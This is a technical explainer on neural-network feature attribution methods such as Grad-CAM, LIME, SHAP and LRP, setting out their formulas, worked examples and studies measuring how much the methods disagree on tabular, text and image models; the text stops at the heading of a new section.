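# Combining several explanation methods into one: why attribution methods disagree and what a fused explanation can show

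## What CAM, LIME, SHAP and LRP compute

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and it is hard to tell from the weights why a picture got a particular score. A common response is to use an attribution method, which takes a trained model and one of its predictions and scores how much each input feature contributed to that prediction. The resulting list of scores is called an attribution. In an image, the features are pixels or small regions, and people usually view the attribution as a heat map over the picture.

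Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. Some researchers combine the scores from several methods into one attribution, called a fused explanation. Others object that the methods measure different things, so the combined score has no specific meaning. Judging between these positions requires knowing fairly precisely what each method computes.

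*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows how explanation methods can disagree about one photograph of a cat and a dog. It presents four heat maps for the class "tiger cat", all computed on the neural network VGG. Guided backpropagation, which uses derivatives, marks fine lines on both animals, and its map for "boxer" is almost the same. Grad-CAM marks a soft blob on the cat and nothing on the dog. Occlusion, which covers parts of the photograph and reruns the network, marks much the same region as Grad-CAM but takes far longer to compute. The fourth map shows the cat's stripes in sharp detail and leaves out the dog.

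Guided Grad-CAM, the map with the stripes, is an early fused explanation whose member methods are Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever either map is zero, so the lines on the dog vanish. Averaging the two maps would have kept those lines but made them fainter.

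### Baseline, completeness and neighbourhood

Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one class on the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and let $\phi_i$ be the attribution to feature $i$. A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to the output the model would have given without that feature. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the method has to substitute another value. The baseline $x'$ is the reference input, or set of inputs, that represents a feature being absent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for object recognition. Other common choices are the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image and random samples from the training set.

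The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs from its baseline value and so accounts for the whole change in $f$.

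An attribution is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, show how little this guarantees by itself. They consider a linear classifier whose output is divided among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The scores have the correct sum, but every score has the same sign as the output, even for features that pushed the output in the opposite direction.

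Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original model over some neighbourhood, meaning a set of altered inputs around the one being explained. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. For the plain gradient, the neighbourhood shrinks to the input itself. Occlusion uses copies of the input that each differ from it in one feature, and LIME uses copies with many features removed at random. This description does not apply to Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation.

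### CAM and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that measure how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each place in the image. Towards the end of the network, the grids get coarser and the patterns correspond more closely to object parts.

Class Activation Mapping (CAM) applies to networks of one particular design. In these, the last step averages each final feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ grid cells and adds up the averages with weights $w_k^c$ to get the score for class $c$. Changing the order of the two sums gives

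$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \Big),$$

and the part in brackets is the heat map: one number per cell, averaging to the class score. The price is that a network of another design needs rebuilding and retraining first. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, a version of VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.4 per cent of test images, against 30.4 per cent for the original.

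Grad-CAM removes that restriction by taking the weights from derivatives. It runs the image forward and computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. It then averages these gradients over each map and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big).$$

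ReLU, the function $\max(0, t)$, sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because cells with negative values probably belong to other classes, and without it the map sometimes highlighted those classes too. On networks with the CAM architecture, Grad-CAM recovers the CAM weights.

For VGG, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells and enlarges it to the size of the picture. With an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so any finer detail in the heat map is interpolated. The scores do not satisfy completeness, and the map shows no evidence against the class.

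### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME only needs to run the model and doesn't use its internals.

A standard segmentation program first cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of similar adjoining pixels. A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, then describes an altered copy $z$, with 1 for a superpixel left as it was and 0 for one greyed out. LIME draws many such strings at random, choosing first how many superpixels to keep and then which. It runs the model on each copy and fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares:

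$$\min_w \sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, so nearly intact copies count most, and $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls as $D$ grows. To keep the explanation short, LIME gives at most $K$ superpixels a non-zero weight, with $K = 10$ in the paper's image example. It picks these superpixels with the lasso, a regression technique, and the fitted weights are the attribution.

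Nothing in the fit requires the weights to sum to the model's output, so LIME is not complete. Its scores also depend on the segmentation, the grey fill, the width $\sigma$ and the random samples. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image and switching patches on and off does not isolate it. They also warn that a model may be too nonlinear near the input for any linear fit, and suggest reporting how good the fit was.

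### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Start with no feature known, where the best guess at the output is its average over the data. Reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change in the expected output when it arrives. In a non-linear model the credit depends on the order of arrival, so SHAP takes the average over all orders:

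$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee prove that these scores are the only additive ones with three properties. Local accuracy is completeness with the average output as the baseline output. Missingness requires that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same.

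The proof takes $v$ as given, but $v$ can be defined in different ways. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the known features, then approximate it by filling in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are not independent, so the two versions differ for photographs.

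The exact sum needs the model's output for every subset of features, $2^d$ of them, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, an approximation that works on any model, samples subsets and solves the same kind of regression as LIME, without the limit on the number of features and with different weights:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

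where $|z'|$ is the number of features switched on. With four superpixels the weight is 1/4 for a copy with one or three of them on and 1/8 for a copy with two. It is infinite for the empty and the intact image, so the fit has to be exact at both, and that makes the result complete. LIME gives a nearly blank image very little weight, while Kernel SHAP gives it as much as a nearly intact one. The two methods can therefore run a model on the very same greyed-out copies and still return different scores.

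### LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. It takes the class score $f(x)$ as the relevance of the output neuron, divides it among the neurons of the layer below, divides each of their shares again, and carries on down to the pixels. Suppose neuron $i$ sends $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $x_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection, and let $z_j$ be the sum of everything $j$ receives, including a constant $b_j$, the bias. In the basic rule of Bach and colleagues each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to what it received:

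$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

LRP is designed to conserve relevance, so the relevance in every layer should sum to $f(x)$. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, by which the current into a junction equals the current out. If conservation held through every layer to the input, the pixel scores would be complete, with a baseline output of zero. In practice, the biases absorb a little relevance unless the user redistributes it.

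The basic rule is unstable. Take a neuron with relevance 1, no bias and two inputs that contribute 3 and −2, so that $z_j = 1$. The inputs receive relevance 3 and −2. If the second contribution were −2.99, then $z_j$ would be 0.01 and the shares would jump to 300 and −299. Several other rules tame this, and on the original neuron they give different answers:

- The epsilon rule adds a small number $\epsilon$ to $z_j$, with the same sign. With an unusually large $\epsilon$ of 0.5 the shares are 2 and −1.33, and a third of the relevance disappears.
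- The alpha-beta rule normalises positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which sum to one. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the shares are 1 and 0. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ they are 2 and −1.
- The gamma rule boosts positive contributions by a factor $1 + \gamma$ before dividing. With $\gamma = 1$ the shares are 1.5 and −0.5.

LRP is therefore a family of methods, which Bach and colleagues define by constraints that several algorithms with different results can satisfy. Users also mix rules within one network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* uses epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and a further rule for pixel inputs at the bottom. One configuration in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses epsilon in the last three layers and alpha-beta with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ below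 them. That paper sets $\epsilon$ to 0.001, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) sets it to 0.1 to get smoother scores. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies this need to tune and mix rules for each dataset as the main weakness of the modified rules. LRP is still used on newer kinds of network. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) cite applications of the gamma rule to Transformers, the design behind today's language models.

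### Other methods that experiments often include

The plain gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. It can miss an important feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$.

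Gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, turns the slope into something more like a contribution, and in a linear model without a constant term it is exactly that. A pixel with the value 0 always scores zero, however, so if 0 encodes black, a black ball on a white background can never light up. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, raise this objection. Their own method deals with a different defect, the speckled look of gradient maps, which they put down to derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images no human could tell apart. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

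$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} \nabla f\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big).$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and more than 50 copies made little further difference.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da.$$

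Integrated gradients is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it gives $x$ the full score of 1 in the flat-function example. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

Occlusion replaces one patch at a time with a reference value and records the drop in the score, $f(x) - f(x \text{ without the patch})$. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), computes a gradient with an altered backward pass. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the rule as setting to zero any unit whose activation was negative in the forward pass or whose value is negative in the backward pass.

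A two-feature function is enough to distinguish most of these methods. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ to contrast Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. The table extends the comparison by applying each method at the input $(2, 3)$, with the baseline $(0, 0)$ if the method needs one. A complete attribution must sum to 2. The table omits Grad-CAM because the function has no convolutional layer.

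| Method | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.76, 0.24 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 2, 2 | 4 |
| SHAP | 1, 1 | 2 |
| LIME | between 2/3 and 1 each, depending on $\sigma$ | 4/3 to 2 |
| LRP, basic rule | 2, 0 | 2 |
| LRP, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2, 0 or 0, 2, depending on the network | 2 |
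| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 or 0, 1, depending on the network | 1 |

All of these rows are calculated correctly. Integrated Gradients credits only $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller input, and so sets the output, all along the line from the baseline. SHAP splits the credit because neither feature can raise the output while the other is at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

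In the two rows that depend on the network, the attributions change with the formula used to compute the minimum. For non-negative inputs, the minimum equals both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Networks built from these two formulas give identical outputs, but both methods credit only $x_1$ in one network and only $x_2$ in the other. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize LRP in general for this kind of discrepancy, because they hold that models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same attributions.

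Some rows agree for a mathematical reason. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP with the basic rule in every layer is the same calculation as gradient times input, and LRP with the epsilon rule comes very close. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses this relation to explain why its maps for the two methods look alike. A fused explanation that includes both methods counts nearly the same calculation twice.

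### Averaging over methods, over noise and over models

Fusing different methods is easy to confuse with two other kinds of averaging, because all of them yield a smoother map.

Fusion combines attributions from different methods for the same model and input. The simplest form is a weighted average, $\sum_m w_m \phi^{(m)}(f, x)$, where $\phi^{(m)}$ is the attribution from member method $m$. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and every member is complete for the same baseline, the average is also complete. This is seldom the case. A Grad-CAM map has no negative values and no fixed unit, while SHAP scores are in units of the model's output, so the scores must be normalised to a common range before they are added. After normalisation, the total generally no longer equals the change in output.

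Averaging over noise means applying one method to one model on many noisy copies of an input and averaging the results. SmoothGrad does this with the gradient, and SmoothLRP does it with LRP. Such an average estimates a well-defined quantity. Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, as long as it keeps the signs of the gradients. Binder and colleagues prove that the LRP average over $m$ noisy copies approaches its expected value with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$.

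Networks that differ only in the random seed of their training can be equally accurate and still give conflicting explanations, so the reason an applicant is given for being refused a loan may depend on the seed. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 such networks on each of five financial datasets and combined samples of them into ensembles. Explanations from two different ensembles were more alike than explanations from two single networks. However, an ensemble's explanations describe the ensemble itself, which is a new model with its own predictions. With plain gradients, averaging the networks' explanations is the same as explaining their averaged model, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

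When attributions vary because of added noise or random seeds, each one is a draw from a known distribution, and averaging more draws gets closer to a quantity that can be defined explicitly. Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and LRP are not draws from a distribution, so their average approaches a definite quantity only if we assume that they all measure the same thing and that each adds its own error.

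## How disagreement is measured and how large it is

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists whether explanation methods disagree on the models people use at work, as they do on a two-feature formula. The interviewees worked for technology and finance companies in the United States and regularly used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often met some form of disagreement between the results. The paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, also includes a survey in which most answers about how to settle such disagreements named a rule of thumb or no method at all.

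Twenty-four of the 25 participants did not count a difference in raw scores as disagreement. They said the scores are not comparable across methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted linear model while SHAP returns Shapley values that add up to a probability. Twenty-one counted a different set of top features as disagreement, and they usually looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen counted a different sign, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than the credit score. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

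### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four look at the top $k$ features of two explanations $a$ and $b$, ranked by the absolute size of their scores. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts the shared features that have the same rank in both explanations. Sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts those with the same rank and sign. Each count is divided by $k$.

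The other two measures work on any set of $n$ features that the user cares about, which can be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. Without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

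Suppose a model refuses a loan, and positive scores count towards the refusal. Method A scores the loan amount at +0.40, a past bankruptcy at +0.30, income at −0.20, the credit score at −0.10 and age at +0.05. Method B scores the same five features, in the same order, at +1.2, −1.5, −2.0, −0.6 and +0.1. The results below use $k = 3$ for the first four measures and all five features for the last two.

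| Measure | Working | Value | Average for two random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | both have the same top three | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | only bankruptcy keeps its rank | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | loan amount and income keep their signs | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Signed rank agreement | no feature keeps both | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rank correlation | $1 - 6 \cdot 8/120$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 7 of 10 pairs | 0.7 | 0.5 |

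The same pair of explanations can thus score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The chance levels in the last column matter as much as the choice of measure. With $d$ features, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of $k/d$ and an average rank agreement of $1/d$. Random signs halve both averages for the signed versions. A feature agreement of 0.7 is far above chance when $k$ is 5 out of 100 features, but no better than chance when it is 5 out of 7.

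### Results on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on four datasets. COMPAS contains seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, labelled as having a high or low risk of reoffending, and German Credit contains twenty about each of 1,000 loan applicants. AG News contains sentences from news articles, and the fourth dataset contains photographs. They used eight predictive models, from logistic regression to the image network ResNet-18, and explained the predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They ran the sampling methods until more samples no longer changed the result much, or with far more samples than earlier work recommends, so random error should account for little of the disagreement they found.

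For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of six methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that the two rankings ran partly in opposite directions. Feature agreement looked better, but with $k = 5$ and seven features, two random lists would share 71 per cent of their top features on average, and any two lists must share at least three of the five. Agreement was lower on German Credit, which has more features to rank. Agreement for neural networks was similar to or lower than that for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate, so different methods go wrong in different ways.

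On the tabular data, the gradient methods formed two groups. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other group. The same split appears in a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return the slope $w_i$, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both return $w_i x_i$. A feature with a steep slope and a small value therefore ranks high in the first group and low in the second.

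The AG News model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Chance alone would give a rank agreement of about 0.02 for a sentence of about 44 words, so the methods agreed only slightly more than chance. LIME had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, and Kernel SHAP only 0.2 to 0.4. The gradient methods agreed with one another better than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. The plain gradient and gradient times input, which had disagreed on COMPAS, shared 61 per cent of their top words on AG News.

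The photographs produced both the highest and the lowest agreement. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Their signed rank agreement, the strictest of the six measures, was 0.82. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

### Why the size of the feature unit matters

Krishna and colleagues conclude from the photographs that disagreement may depend heavily on how finely the image is divided. However, their comparison changes the methods as well as the feature size. LIME and Kernel SHAP solve the same kind of regression, so they would be similar on features of any size. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad come from the two groups of methods that already disagreed on COMPAS.

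There are still good reasons to expect an effect of size. The superpixels in this experiment came from segmentation maps that outline objects. Removing a whole object can change the output a great deal, and a few large effects are easy to rank. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, almost none of which matters alone, and neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. The ranking of pixels therefore depends on tiny differences, which a small change in the method can reverse.

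Speech allows a cleaner test, because the same recording can be cut into fine or coarse units. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained the speech model wav2vec2 nine times with different random seeds on each of three tasks: recognising a speaker, a speaker's gender, and the intent of a spoken command. For each attribution method, they measured how much the top 20 per cent of features overlapped between two of the nine models. This measures agreement between models under one method, so differences between methods don't confound the effect of the unit.

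With fine units, the overlap was mostly below 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for random scores. LIME on 0.01-second slices did barely better than chance. Silencing whole words at a time and recording the effect helped, but only for spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. Averaging the fine scores within each word afterwards did not help. No unit gave reliable results for identifying speakers or their gender, where the cues run through the whole recording. Coarse units therefore raise agreement when they match something the model relies on, and they have to be chosen before the attribution is computed.

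For the same reason, Sarpong and Commey begin their procedure for investigating a disagreement by checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Grad-CAM with cells of 16 by 16 pixels and a gradient map with single pixels fail this check because their features differ.

### From LSTMs to language models

An LSTM and ResNet-18 are small, dated networks, and most models for text and many for images are now transformers. The first evidence that this change of architecture matters predates the work of Krishna and colleagues. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP on 500 texts from each of five datasets. DeepLIFT passes scores backwards through the network, much as LRP does, but scores each neuron relative to its value at the baseline.

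They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If $P$ is the pairwise rank agreement and there are no ties, then $\tau = 2P - 1$. The average $\tau$ between attribution methods was 0.43 on an LSTM that reads in both directions and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer. This means that two methods ordered about 71 per cent of word pairs alike on the LSTM and about 55 per cent on the transformer, where chance would give 50. These averages leave out pairs of methods that share an algorithm, such as Integrated Gradients and the SHAP approximation built on it. On sentences from film reviews, $\tau$ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 on the LSTM but 0.05 on DistilBERT. A follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), again found low correlations on a transformer and gives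 two examples in which the average over all methods was 0.01 and 0.05.

Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate Shapley values in different ways, had an average correlation of only 0.28 over both models. Neely and colleagues nevertheless do not treat low agreement as a sign of poor quality. Other researchers had rejected attention weights as explanations because the weights correlated weakly with established methods. That reasoning assumes a single ideal ranking. If several rankings are equally faithful, rank correlation makes sound methods look worse than they are.

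The pairs that agree best also change from one study to the next. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), LIME and a variant of SHAP were the closest pair on text, while every pair that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input was in the group with the least agreement. This is the reverse of the pattern on AG News. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) examined models that summarise news articles and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between DeepLIFT and attention, but only 0.10 between LIME and attention and 0.15 between LIME and a gradient version of SHAP. LIME agreed least with the other methods here, although it had agreed most with them in the study by Krishna and colleagues. A user therefore cannot look up in advance which member methods will give similar scores on a new model.

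For language models that write free text, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured how often attribution methods picked the same explanation as best. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations of each answer. Each attribution method scored the words of the prompt for their influence on the answer and on each explanation. The best explanation was the one whose word ranking correlated most closely with that of the answer. LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients that works on word embeddings picked the same best explanation about 20 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected if each picked at random from the five.

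This figure compares choices of explanation, so it does not directly show how much the two methods differ on individual words. Random error in LIME, which used 500 altered prompts, could also explain part of it. A second result is harder to explain by random error. Admoni and colleagues trained the models to prefer the explanations that one method ranked highest. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not to the other attribution method. If both methods were noisy measurements of the same quantity, training on the first should also have improved the score from the second.

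### Heat maps on recent vision networks

On vision transformers, agreement between methods depends heavily on the network's design. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) computed Shapley values for the segments of 50 images, averaging over 64 random orders of adding the segments, and correlated them with heat maps from other methods. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these values was 0.52 on Swin-T, 0.45 on PVT-v2 and 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. They attribute the low correlation on EfficientViT-B2 to its simplified form of attention, which leaves no final grid of features for Grad-CAM to weight. Their own variant of LRP reached 0.42 on that network. Fusing Grad-CAM with SHAP would therefore combine two moderately similar maps on Swin-T but two almost unrelated ones on EfficientViT-B2.

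Agreement was similarly moderate in a medical application that used convolutional networks. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, explained an ensemble of six networks that tells two malaria parasites apart in blood images. They kept the top quarter of each heat map from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP and computed the intersection over union, which is the area both maps mark divided by the area at least one marks. Across pairs of methods, the average intersection over union was 0.58 and the average rank correlation was 0.52. An intersection over union of 0.58 means that two maps share about 73 per cent of their marked area, compared with 25 per cent for random maps. Each LIME map used only 100 altered images, so some of the disagreement may be sampling error.

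Even closely related attribution methods can disagree enough to reverse a conclusion about the models they explain. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changes the heat maps of three chest X-ray networks. They used two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights every cell by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature maps using higher-order derivatives. The test images were 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly before and after fine-tuning. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3's maps were the most stable, with an overlap of 0.78 between the two stages, compared with 0.70 for DenseNet201. Under Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's maps were the most stable at 0.69, and InceptionV3 fell to 0.64. A hospital that wanted the network with the most stable explanations would therefore choose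 differently depending on the method.

### Loan and income data in 2026

Tabular models have changed less than text and image models, and SHAP and LIME are still the usual pair for explaining them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) audited an ensemble of five models that predicts loan defaults from 17 features. For each method, it ranked the features by the average size of their scores over many applicants. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but two random top tens out of 17 would share about six on average, and eight or more about one time in twenty.

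The two methods agreed poorly on the order of the features. Only one feature, the loan as a share of income, was in the top three of both, ranking first under SHAP and third under LIME. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Among the eight shared features, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.43, meaning that the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. With so few features, this correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.18$).

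Pratama and Tseng also applied SHAP to each of the ensemble's five component models separately, and the resulting rankings had an average $\tau$ of 0.78. Changing the model therefore altered the ranking less than changing from SHAP to LIME did. Some of the difference between the two methods could come from the samples, since the SHAP ranking used 100 applicants and the LIME ranking used 50.

### Disagreement between methods and variation between runs

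LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so either method can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation first and then used it as a baseline. The model was a random forest that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Patel explained the same 120 predictions repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

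Patel then kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it. The six conditions used three, five or ten bands, either equally wide or holding roughly equal numbers of people. At most 5.8 per cent of the predicted classes changed. Kernel SHAP's score for age changed in all six conditions, by 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between seeds. LIME's score changed by more than its own variation in only two, both with three bands. When the scores were rescaled to shares of the total, SHAP's change was 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's. The order of the features barely changed for either method, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 between the rankings before and after.

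A routine step in preparing the data can therefore increase the difference between SHAP and LIME scores while barely changing the rankings or any measure that relies on them. Patel suggests several reasons for the difference between the two methods, which may all hold, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them. One is that SHAP is complete, so a shift in the output must show up in some feature's score, whereas LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its linear model. Another is that LIME fits a single line across several age bands, which may smooth away the steps between them. The explanations before and after banding used the same random draws, so a change smaller than the variation between seeds can still be real.

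These figures indicate roughly how much disagreement noise alone could produce. If two methods ranked the features identically apart from independent random errors, the correlation between them would be about the square root of the product of their own run-to-run correlations. With Patel's values, that is $\sqrt{0.997 \times 0.944} \approx 0.97$. In the loan audit, the rank correlation between SHAP and LIME on the shared features was 0.52. The audit used a different model and settings, and eight features give only a loose estimate, but noise of the size Patel measured would explain very little of this disagreement.

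On images, however, two runs of the same method can disagree. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) compares independent runs of Kernel SHAP on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that cuts a standard picture into 49 patches. For two runs with 500 altered images each, the ten highest-scoring patches had an intersection over union of 0.21, or about three and a half patches in common, where chance would give two. Doubling the samples in one run raised the overlap only to 0.23.

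Under these conditions, a second method that shares three or four of its top ten patches with Kernel SHAP agrees with it as well as Kernel SHAP agrees with itself. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend comparing each method with a run of the same method on a much larger budget before reporting that two methods disagree.

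## The view that the methods answer different questions

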